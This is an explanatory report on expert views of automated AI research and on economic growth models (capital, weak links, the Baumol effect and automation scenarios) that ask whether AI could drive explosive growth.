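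In these interviews, a process counted as an intelligence explosion only if AI reached a point where it kept improving itself without people. Nearly all 25 participants accepted that this was possible. Field and colleagues report one exception in one passage and two in another. Seventeen participants described a similar path to it, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of research projects, and finally runs whole projects alone. Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

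They disagreed about how hard the last step would be. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even people with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which. AI trained on existing work would tend to learn what is typical rather than exceptional. A researcher at a leading company took nearly the opposite view, arguing that the key threshold was whether a model could judge its own answers, and that once models could do this, human time would stop limiting progress.

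Sixteen participants expressed some technical doubt about explosive growth in AI capabilities. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. So participants quite commonly accepted that AI could improve itself but doubted that this would lead to an explosion.

The sharpest divide was between company researchers and academics. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often thought it would need conceptual breakthroughs. There were exceptions in both groups. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher rejected the idea of a sudden explosion because "it seems much more gradual".

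Participants had several explanations for the divide. Company researchers said they discussed self-improving AI regularly and their leaders encouraged it. One academic said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former company researcher said people inside the companies had repeatedly heard arguments that progress would stall and seen those arguments turn out to be wrong. Others pointed out that believers are more likely to join these companies, and that companies have investors to impress.

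Company researchers have watched AI improve, which is a good reason to listen to them about how soon AI will be able to do research. That experience is less useful for judging what happens afterwards, because nobody has yet watched AI research run without people. Similarly, academics can point to AI's long history of broken promises as a reason to doubt confident dates, but that history has little bearing on whether a machine that could do research would speed up progress.

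One set of answers in Field and colleagues' study suggests another reason for a lag, although they didn't ask about economic growth. They asked whether companies would release AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it for internal use and a fifth expected a public release. The others thought it would depend on the company or the government. Ten participants noted that computing power used to serve customers can't be used for research. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. If companies reasoned this way, AI could improve very quickly while most businesses kept using older models. But ten participants thought companies would need the revenue from releasing their best systems, since they depend on investors to pay for the next ones.

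### Newer evidence

Some of the milestones the interviewees were watching for have come close since 2025. One company researcher wanted to see AI complete software tasks that take people 40 hours, and guessed that this would take about five more doublings in task length at roughly four months each, or until spring 2027. METR's November 2026 figure of 27 hours is less than one doubling short of 40 hours.

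Experts on the LEAP panel underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a related measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33 percent of the hard problems in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one recent set of those problems soon after the survey closed. The dates forecast in 2023 for automating AI researchers may well be too late for the same reason.

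In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research if necessary. It says that the speedup from automation is hard to predict, but that there is a "real risk" of AI improving too fast for people to understand or control. The number of signatures shows that many insiders take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, though people can sign while thinking the risk is fairly small.

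Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, 35 percent said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39 percent said faster progress would. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, and people can want to slow AI down for many reasons besides an intelligence explosion.

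The divide between companies and universities looks less clear among senior researchers. The 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues urges governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. Its authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, as well as prominent academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. Their agreement makes the idea harder to dismiss as something only AI companies believe, though it doesn't show what most academics think.

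## Why do some growth models predict an explosion?

An intelligence explosion would take place in AI research. Whether economic output would also explode depends on what limits growth today, which in the standard economic account is labour. A country can invest in more machines and buildings, but investment can't produce more workers. When economists change their usual equations so that it can, and change little else, the equations often give growth of 20 or 30 percent a year or more.

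### Why more machines aren't enough today

Economists often write output as

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, and *A* is technology, which raises how much capital and labour can produce. The powers of one-third and two-thirds are roughly the shares of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. They add up to one because a country that doubled both its factories and its workforce could run two copies of its old economy and double its output. The second copy wouldn't need new ideas, since any number of factories can use the same design.

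If only capital doubles, output rises by 26 percent. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of handing out more and more laptops around the world. The first laptops make people more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use additional ones.

These diminishing returns limit how far investment can carry growth. Each year the capital stock gains what the economy invests and loses what wears out:

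growth of capital = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − rate of wear

Suppose a country's capital is worth three years of output, 5 percent of that capital wears out each year, and the country invests 22.5 percent of its output. Capital then grows by 22.5 / 3 − 5 = 2.5 percent a year. But if capital doubled while labour and technology stayed the same, each unit of capital would produce 37 percent less, and the same rate of investment would no longer replace the capital that wears out.

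Long-run growth therefore has to come from more workers or better technology. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, describe technology with a second equation:

growth of *A* is proportional to *R*^λ / *A*^β

*R* is the amount of research effort. The number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much extra researchers add, given that some of them duplicate each other's work. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that λ/β is about one-third for the US economy, so research effort has to double three times for technology to double once. As long as people do the research, technology can keep growing steadily only if the number of researchers keeps growing too.

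### When machines can do the work

Now suppose that AI and robots can do every job. Investment can then produce workers as well as equipment. Trammell and Korinek begin with the extreme case, in which machines are a perfect replacement for people:

*Y* = *qK* + *bL*

A unit of capital produces *q* on its own, and a worker produces *b*. As machines multiply, the human part of output becomes negligible, and output simply rises in step with capital. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note on how AI might widen the gap between rich and poor countries, writes the resulting growth rate as

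*g* = *sq* − *d*

where *s* is the share of output invested and *d* is the rate of wear. This is the earlier formula for capital, except that *q* no longer falls as capital accumulates.

The crucial assumption is that machines can replace workers, even if imperfectly. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour only has to exceed one, so that enough machines, perhaps a very large number, can make up for any missing worker. According to the evidence Trammell and Korinek cite, the elasticity today is one or lower, and scarce labour limits what extra machines can add.

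This step alone does not produce an explosion. With capital worth three years of output and 22.5 percent of output invested, the formula still gives growth of 2.5 percent a year. Growth would no longer fade if technology stood still, but it would speed up only if the investment share or the output of each machine rose.

Technical progress raises the output of each machine. If *q* increased by 1 percent a year, about the recent pace of US TFP growth, output would at first grow by 3.5 percent a year, with 2.5 points coming from extra machines and one point from better ones. This is also the economists' median forecast for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario. Growth would then gradually rise, because better machines also build new machines faster. After 70 years *q* would have doubled, and output would be growing by 11 percent a year. If technology advanced ten times as fast, as most AI researchers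 think likely within thirty years of HLMI, growth would start at 12.5 percent and reach 20 percent after about seven years.

Full automation of work is therefore compatible with anything from ordinary growth to an explosion, depending on how productive the machines are and how quickly they improve. Trammell and Korinek argue that some acceleration is hard to avoid in the very long run. If machines can do all work at *some* price, and wages keep rising, the machines will eventually be worth buying even if they never get cheaper. The argument doesn't establish when this would happen, and the wait could be very long.

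### When machines also produce the ideas

If machines do the research as well, research effort grows with the capital stock. More output pays for more machines, which find more ideas, which raise output again. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, examined what happens when AI automates both production and research. Trammell and Korinek restate their condition for an explosion using a simple pair of equations:

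*Y* = *A* × *K*^α, and growth of *A* is proportional to *K*^λ / *A*^β

The number α measures how much output responds to extra capital when the human workforce stays the same size. If capital keeps pace with output, the first equation makes *K* proportional to *A*^(1/(1 − α)). Putting this into the second equation shows that the growth of technology is proportional to *A* raised to the power λ/(1 − α) − β. If that power is positive, every advance makes the next one come faster. The condition for this is

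λ/β + α > 1

Today α and λ/β are each about one-third. Their sum is about two-thirds, so on these figures, machines that did all the research but left most other work to people would not set off an explosion. Research on AI software may, however, give better returns than research in general. If machines did all the work in production too, α would be close to one, and the condition would hold easily. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review of the arguments on both sides, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate that any α above 0.68 is enough.

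These models predict an explosion even when ideas become much harder to find, but only if machines do most of the work in production.

For example, if the growth rate doubles every time output doubles, and the first doubling takes 20 years, then the second takes 10, the third takes 5, and output becomes infinite after 40 years. Infinite output is impossible, and critics have treated this prediction as a reason to distrust the models. Davidson replies that every model applies only within limits, and that some models reach 30 percent growth without predicting infinite output. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves open how far growth would rise before something outside the model stopped it.

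Automated research might also speed up less than the equation implies. Some experiments have to happen one after another, which could limit the pace of discovery however many machines take part. Incentives could weaken too, because an inventor profits only until a better invention comes along. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose between radical and incremental research. Under certain conditions, automating more of the research encourages radical projects at first, but beyond some point the threat of being overtaken pushes firms towards incremental ones. Knowledge may still grow faster, because advances come more often.

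Neither problem would keep growth ordinary if machines could do everything else. Even if technology advances at a constant rate, fully automating production makes the growth rate rise, as in the example above. The sceptic's best target is therefore the assumption that machines can replace workers throughout the economy.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) predicts an explosion from a model with no researchers. It starts from the observation that AI learns a job from data about how people or machines do it, which production generates as a by-product. More data makes machines better at the jobs they already do and enables them to do new ones.

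With a fixed amount of capital, this process eventually becomes very slow. The share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of time. If that share fell in proportion to 1/*t*, getting down to 1 percent would take ten times as long as getting down to 10 percent. But when Farboodi and colleagues let the economy invest in more capital, output explodes within a finite time, even if extra data helps less and less and machines wear out quickly. Wages stagnate in the long run.

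The contrast between the two versions shows how much their predictions depend on investment. Both assume that machines could do any task with enough data, and that data never loses its value. The second assumption is doubtful for jobs that keep changing, since a record of how accountants worked in 2026 may be of little use once the tax rules change.

### Did the same loop operate before 1880?

Davidson argues that growth has already accelerated in the way the explosive models describe. By the estimates he uses, world output first grew by more than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, by more than 0.3 percent around 1400, and by more than 3 percent shortly after 1900. For most of that time, extra output meant extra food, which allowed more people to survive. More people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output further. More output could therefore produce more labour, as it would again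 with AI workers.

From about 1880, families in the richest countries had fewer children as they grew wealthier. More output no longer led to more people, and growth in output per person settled at around 2 percent a year. On this account, AI would restore the feedback loop. It would also remove a limit on how fast the loop can run, because human populations can grow by only a few percent a year.

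Some evidence for the loop comes from five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. The economist Michael Kremer found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population some 10,000 years earlier, as one would expect if more people produce more ideas. But five cases is a very small sample, and Davidson notes that Eurasia may simply have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

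The older output figures are also very uncertain, and growth may have jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution, instead of accelerating over a long period. A model by Davidson's colleague David Roodman, fitted to the whole series, gave 2043 as the median date for the first year of growth above 30 percent. Yet models of this type imply that growth should already be about 7 percent a year. When Davidson adjusted for the slower growth of recent decades, the predicted date of the explosion moved about 40 years later. The historical record makes it hard to rule out another rise in growth, but it's a poor guide to when one might happen.

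### How confident are the people making the case?

Davidson defines explosive growth as the world economy growing by more than 30 percent a year. He thinks there is a more than 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time for explosive growth this century, and a more than one in three chance that such growth follows if the AI arrives in time. Multiplying these gives the overall probability in his conclusion, more than 10 percent, although an appendix puts his estimate at about 30 percent. He also considers stagnation highly plausible, because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers.

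He contrasts his view with an earlier survey on growth to 2100, in which every expert gave a 90 percent chance that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average. Those experts had received no information about how AI might raise growth, so their answers are weak evidence for or against his argument. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues were given a detailed description of very capable AI, so their forecasts are much harder to dismiss.

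Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident than Davidson. Assuming that AI can do nearly all human work by the end of this century, they consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", which on their scale means a probability of 33 to 66 percent. They think anything below 20 percent is unreasonably low.

They reach this estimate after considering nine objections, including regulation, slow automation, AI that can't be trusted to do what people want, and a preference for goods made by humans. They give five of the objections a 10 to 33 percent chance each of preventing explosive growth, and the other four a 1 to 10 percent chance. If the objections were independent, with 20 percent for each of the five and 5 percent for each of the four, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be only 27 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu's odds are higher because they expect the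 objections to be correlated, so that if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too. For example, if many machines working in parallel turn out to be very good at solving problems, they could help people overcome several obstacles at once.

Erdil and Besiroglu's case against regulation as an obstacle is weaker than it looks. They point out that from the 1780s to the 1840s Britain tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country, and that smugglers defeated the ban. But Britain was trying to keep its technology from foreigners while using it freely at home, so the episode doesn't show that a government would fail if it restricted the use of AI in its own hospitals and courts. Their stronger point is that a country that held back would give up enormous gains in wealth and military power while its rivals went ahead.

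Others doubt that such models can support any probability estimate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) describes both reports as useful thought experiments with limited methods. Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu largely accept the underlying worry, since they apply equations fitted to growth of a few percent a year to an economy unlike any that has existed.

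Economists who write about explosive models don't necessarily expect an explosion soon. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the years to 2030. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth.

### Can investment keep up?

A natural objection is that capital takes time and resources to build, even if robots build it. The formula *g* = *sq* − *d* shows how much a country would have to invest. The table assumes that 5 percent of capital wears out each year.

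| Value of capital | Investment needed for 2.5% growth | For 15% growth | For 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years of output | 22.5% of output | 60% | 105% |
| 2 years of output | 15% | 40% | 70% |
| 1 year of output | 7.5% | 20% | 35% |

The first row is close to the situation today. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock in 2019 at about $70 trillion, or three and a half years of output. With capital worth three years of output, growth of 30 percent is impossible, because the country would have to invest more than it produces. Growth of 15 percent would require investing 60 percent of output, leaving 40 percent for consumption instead of 77.5 percent.

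That would cut consumption almost in half at first. If 15 percent growth began immediately, consumption would take about six years to catch up with where it would otherwise have been, and would then far exceed it. No voter or pension fund has yet faced such a choice, but some people would accept the trade-off, and higher returns might persuade them to save more. The 18 percent growth rate that Latham-Proença uses comes from a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which capital is worth two years of output, 10 percent of it wears out each year, and households choose to invest 56 percent of output.

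The better reply to the objection is that capital could become more productive. Many offices and factories stand empty at night, but machines could use them around the clock. Machine workers might also cost far less than the value of what they produce. If capital were worth only one year of output, 15 percent growth would require investing 20 percent of output, less than the 22.5 percent that 2.5 percent growth requires in the first row.

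However, robots and chips may wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings do. If 30 percent of capital had to be replaced each year, growing 15 percent a year would require investing 45 percent of output, even if the capital stock were worth only one year of output.

Nobody knows how much output a fully automated economy would get from its capital. Latham-Proença admits having no credible estimate for capital that includes robots, data centres, power systems, factories and mines, and so takes a growth rate from Korinek and Suh instead of calculating one.

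### The price of a machine worker

Erdil and Besiroglu approach the same question by asking what it would cost to build a machine that does one person's work. They take an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computing operations a second. At 2023 prices, enough chips to match this cost about $15,000. In their model, where technology stands still, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if a machine worker costs less than

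$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is again the share of output invested. With 20 percent invested, the limit is $15,000, so their estimate only just meets it. In terms of the table, this is an economy whose machines and other capital are together worth about eight months of output. The calculation ignores wear. If 30 percent of the capital wore out each year, the country would have to invest 40 percent of its output, which some East Asian countries have done.

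The result depends heavily on the cost of a machine worker. If matching the brain took ten times as much computing, a machine worker would cost $150,000, and Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth would then look unlikely. But they report that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years. At that rate, it falls tenfold in a little over eight years. More efficient software would lower the cost further.

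They also leave out the cost of robot bodies. They mention that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost around $100,000 in 2015. If every machine worker needed a $100,000 body as well as $15,000 of chips, and 20 percent of output were invested, their model would give growth of only about 7 percent a year before subtracting wear. If each robot worked day and night, replacing four people, growth would be about 19 percent. Many jobs need no body, and mass production could make robots much cheaper. Still, the price of robots could determine whether full automation brings growth of 5 percent or 30 percent.

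Most definitions used in forecasts of human-level AI require only that it be about as cheap as the people it replaces. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, an American worker earns roughly $230,000 in three years. In the same calculation, a machine that cost this much and lasted three years would give growth of 4 or 5 percent before wear, and wear would cancel all of it. AI that only matched human wages would therefore not cause an explosion in their model. It would have to become many times cheaper than people, which may happen soon after it matches their wages or may take decades.

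### Energy, land and chips

Machines also need things that investment can't easily multiply, such as land, energy and minerals. Trammell and Korinek add these to their model as a single input in fixed supply. If its share of income stays constant, then with full automation

long-run growth = growth of technology / natural resources' share of income

That share is below 5 percent today. With a share of 5 percent and technology improving by 1 percent a year, output would grow by 20 percent a year. If the share were 20 percent, output would grow by only 5 percent a year.

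The assumption of a constant share is therefore very important. If machines can't easily operate with less energy or land, energy and land would become scarcer and more expensive as machines multiplied, and their share of income would rise until they limited growth. Trammell and Korinek cite studies in which energy is hard to replace in the short run but easier in the long run, so a sudden expansion would face more difficulty than a gradual one.

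The world economy is still far from its physical limits. It uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface, and people have built on about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. But if output grew by 30 percent a year and efficiency didn't improve, energy use would equal all that sunlight in little more than 30 years, and buildings would cover all the habitable land in about 16. Nobody would allow either, so an explosion would have to end early or rely on big gains in efficiency. Even if it ended early, it could first multiply output many times over.

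For the coming decades, the more pressing limit is how fast people and machines can build power stations, chip factories and robots. China's economy grew about 10 percent a year for decades, and close to 15 percent in some years, while it was catching up with richer countries and could copy their technology. Erdil and Besiroglu find that a delay of a few years between investing and having a working machine would lower growth only slightly in their model. The delay would prevent an explosion if some essential part of the capital stock, perhaps power grids or mines, could expand only much more slowly than the rest of the economy.

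Chips have met this test so far. The computing power of Nvidia's installed chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, or about 130 percent growth a year. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the stock of chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. If the stock keeps growing at that pace, about three and a half years later it could run as many virtual workers as there are people in the US labour force.

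Growth like this is easier while an industry is small. The United States spent about $0.5 trillion on information processing equipment in 2024, less than 2 percent of its GDP, so chipmakers and data centres could expand by drawing money, power and engineers from the rest of the economy. Ten times that spending would be about 17 percent of GDP. Beyond that point, the industry could keep growing this fast only if the rest of the economy also grew much faster, or if each dollar bought far more computing.

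### Robots that build robots

An explosion could in principle begin in one part of the economy. Trammell and Korinek describe a case, drawn from work by the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, in which machines can build more machines without human help, but producing consumer goods and services still requires human labour. The stock of machines then grows at the rate *sq* − *d*, as it does with full automation.

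How much consumers gain depends on how well machines can help the remaining workers. If consumption rises with the one-third power of capital, as output does in the first equation of this section, then a machine stock growing by 30 percent a year raises consumption by 10 percent a year. If human labour is harder to replace than that, the number of workers and their productivity still limit consumption, no matter how many robots there are. A robot industry could then keep building more robots, factories and solar panels while haircuts and nursing care improved no faster than they do now.

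Such an industry would need machines that could mine ore, make chips, assemble robots and repair power lines. When Trammell and Korinek revised their review in September 2025, one of them was studying the supply chains for robots and computer equipment and had found little evidence that an explosion of this kind had begun.

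## How can a few unautomated tasks hold back the whole economy?

Models of explosive growth assume that machines can replace workers throughout the economy. If people still have to do part of the work, growth depends on how large that part is and how quickly it shrinks.

Suppose every product needs every task in fixed proportion, as a loaf of bread needs someone to mix the dough, bake it and sell it. Suppose machines then take over a share *s* of the work at no cost, and the workers who used to do it move to the remaining tasks. The whole workforce now does 1 − *s* of the work, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *s*) times as many workers as before, and output rises by the same factor.

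| Share of work that machines do | Output, as a multiple of its old level | Growth per year if the change takes 20 years | Growth per year if it takes 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 10 | 12% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 100 | 26% | 9.6% |

If machines do half of the work, output only doubles, even if the machines are free. The growth in the table comes on top of growth from other causes, but it stops once machines have taken over everything they can. Only the bottom row reaches the explosive range, and only if the change takes about 20 years. Automating the first 90 percent of the work multiplies output by ten, and going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten again, so the last few tasks have a disproportionately large effect on output.

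Economists call tasks that limit output in this way weak links. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones argues that weak links will probably slow any acceleration in growth. His main illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold and no other part could make up for them (quoted by the journal's managing editor in Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

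### How easily one task can replace another

Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption. A hospital with better scans needs fewer exploratory operations, so more of one task can partly make up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily this happens. Economists usually write output as

*Y* = (Σ *w*ᵢ × *y*ᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where *y*ᵢ is how much of task *i* the economy gets done and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that task in output. Suppose machines vastly increase the output of half the tasks, by weight, while the other half stays the same. The table shows how many times larger total output becomes.

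| Elasticity σ | Half the tasks increase 100-fold | Half the tasks increase 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, output soon reaches a ceiling, and further progress on the automated tasks adds almost nothing. At one, there is no ceiling, and every improvement still raises output, though less than proportionally. Above one, the economy can largely rely on whatever machines make abundant.

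The table assumes that nobody changes jobs. If workers move to the remaining tasks, as in the opening example, free machines multiply output by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(1/(1 − σ))

When σ is zero, this expression gives the earlier result, in which automating 90 percent of the work raises output tenfold. The increase is 27-fold when σ is 0.3 and 100-fold when σ is 0.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same expression as an upper limit on research while people still do part of it.

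The gain from automation depends heavily on whether the workers it replaces can move to other tasks. According to Conversable Economist, Jones calculates that if AI replaced all cognitive labour, and this accounted for half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19 percent. The standard formula gives this figure with an elasticity of 0.2, but it holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which assumes that the accountants and lawyers whom AI replaced would add nothing to those tasks. If all the inputs that AI freed could move to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, output would be 2.4 times its old level. The actual gain would lie between the two, depending on how many accountants could become electricians or nurses, and how soon.

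### Why spending shifts to what stays expensive

Weak links also explain how growth can slow down while technology keeps improving rapidly. Suppose people spend half their income on things machines make and half on things workers make. Each year, machines become 20 percent more productive and workers 1 percent. At first the economy grows by the average of the two, 10.5 percent a year.

As machine-made things get cheaper, people buy more of them. But if the elasticity is below one, they don't buy enough more to offset the fall in price, so a growing share of their income goes to things that people make. After 27 years, machines have become 100 times as productive relative to people. If the elasticity is 0.5, only 9 percent of spending now goes to what machines make, so growth has fallen to 2.7 percent a year even though machines are still improving by 20 percent a year.

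Economists call this the Baumol effect, or cost disease, after William Baumol. Jones (2025) summarises it by saying that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". His favourite example is computers. An ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. In a talk in May 2026, Jones showed that information technology has stayed below 5 percent of the US economy since the 1980s, because its price fell so fast.

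Automation can benefit the people who do the remaining work. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones argues this is because radiologists do much more than read scans, so a machine that reads scans makes the rest of their work more valuable.

The Baumol effect doesn't prevent a boom, though. In the example above, output more than quadruples over 27 years as growth slows to 2.7 percent. The final growth rate alone doesn't show how much richer people became. Such a boom could fit into the fifteen years that the survey by Karger and colleagues left out.

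### What automation has done since 1950

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how much weak links have mattered so far. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and in US private business as a whole, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in different years. The estimated share of tasks automated in private business was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

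Over the same period, machines took over most of the tasks that people were still doing in 1950, but the share of income going to the owners of capital rose only from 35 to 42 percent, as we would expect from the Baumol effect.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers improve at theirs. They also calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had still improved their existing machines as they did, the country would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023. Better machines add little to output if they keep doing the same tasks, because the tasks they don't do hold it back.

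Another of their results applies to human-level AI. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine becomes just as cheap, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. AI that can do every job at the same cost as people would therefore add nothing to productivity on the day it arrived.

These numbers depend on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast automation has gone. If it has gone half as fast as estimated, machines could be improving by as little as 0.1 points a year more than workers. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the key "weak link" in their results.

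The elasticity is almost as uncertain. They assume 0.3, partly because studies of capital and labour find low values. Korinek and colleagues, in the Anthropic Institute's model of AI and the economy, use 0.5, a figure that goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, but note that other estimates are above one, which would remove the ceiling. None of these estimates comes from an economy where machines did most of the work for almost nothing. Firms in such an economy would have strong reasons to redesign their products to need less of whatever task was still scarce, which would raise the elasticity.

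### Growth as the human share shrinks

As long as the division of income between capital and labour is stable, Jones and Tonetti's model implies a simple rule:

growth of output per person ≈ growth of workers' own productivity + rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / (1 − σ)

They assume that workers get 0.5 percent better at their remaining tasks each year. The human share of tasks has shrunk by about 1.7 percent a year since 1950, so the rule gives growth of about 2.9 percent a year. Other causes slow growth slightly, which brings the result close to the actual rate of 2 percent.

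Under the rule, explosive growth of 20 percent a year in output per person would require the human share of tasks to halve every five or six years. When that share shrinks by 1.7 percent a year, it halves about every 40 years. People still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023, and at the faster pace they would do less than 2 percent after two decades. Someone who expects AI to take over nearly all work within 20 years should therefore expect roughly explosive growth, even if weak links strongly limit output.

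Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which more output pays for more research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. In the slower of two versions, machines throughout the economy keep improving at their historical pace in US private business. In the faster version, they all improve as quickly as machines have in the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers.

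In the slower version, growth rises to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would be with constant growth. In the faster version, growth passes 6 percent in 2030 and approaches 10 percent in 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

These figures come from the March 2026 draft and have changed between versions. In the January draft, the slower version made people 19 percent richer by 2060. In May, Jones showed a faster version that reached 13 percent growth in 2040. The faster version begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the historical rate, and growth takes 40 years to explode. If machines in general were only now starting to improve like computers, the explosion would come well into the 2060s on the same path.

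Long-run growth depends on the last few tasks. If machines eventually do all of them, growth explodes, as in the models of full automation. If 3 percent of tasks stay with people forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. But in the slower version, these paths look the same for the next 75 years. A forecast to 2050 therefore depends much more on how fast machines take over tasks than on whether some tasks can never be automated.

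Jones and Tonetti also consider an intermediate case, in which the human share dwindles but never reaches zero. Even at the slower speed, growth then gradually moves towards 19 percent a year. This figure equals Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ), where Φ is the strength of the loop from output to ideas to automation and back to output. They assume that population grows 1 percent a year and that Φ is 0.95, and the result is very sensitive to Φ. If Φ were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 percent, and if it were above one, growth would explode.

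Jones thinks the future probably lies between explosive growth and business as usual. In his journal article, he writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automated almost all weak links. According to the author's note in a Chinese translation, 冷眸 (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, Anthropic approached him after he had finished the article, and he has been on its paid staff since 30 June 2026.

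### From half a point to 15 percent a year

Jones is also one of the economists behind the Anthropic Institute's model, which produces much faster growth. Korinek and colleagues consider only AI that does cognitive work and leave out advances in robotics. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
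| How much of that work people actually do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP at the start of 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, the model has growth of 2 percent a year. The first three assumptions largely determine the results, because the gain in TFP is roughly

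labour's share of income × share of work affected × share of that work done with AI × gain on each task

where the last term is a logarithm: 0.30 in the modest scenario and 0.80 in the extreme one. None of the first three assumptions differs by more than a factor of three between those scenarios. Multiplied together, they make the gain in the extreme scenario 20 times as large. Two people could therefore disagree only moderately about what AI can do, how widely people will use it and how much it will help, and still have completely different expectations for the economy.

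In a survey for the same study, the median answers of 10,980 American adults implied GDP about 8 percent higher in 2030, close to the substantial scenario.

The extreme scenario shows that the economy can boom despite weak links. The elasticity is only 0.5, and AI affects no physical work. But the share of labour tasks left to people shrinks by more than 8 percent a year from mid-2026, about five times the historical rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate. Faster research contributes almost nothing to this boom. By 2030 it has raised the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate because their model leaves out some of the feedback from research to automation.

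One good reason to doubt that growth of 15 percent could come so soon or last is that the extreme scenario needs 56 percent more capital by 2030 than the economy would have without AI. Capital in the model is worth three and a half years of output, so investors would have to put in nearly two extra years' worth of output in about three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that saving at historical rates would supply less capital than they assume. They argue that most of the extra capital would be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and companies can build in a year or two.

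Growth would also fall back once AI had taken over the tasks of cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of American workers, unless robots could take over the remaining work. The 15 percent is therefore the rate during the transition, and the model can't show what happens afterward.

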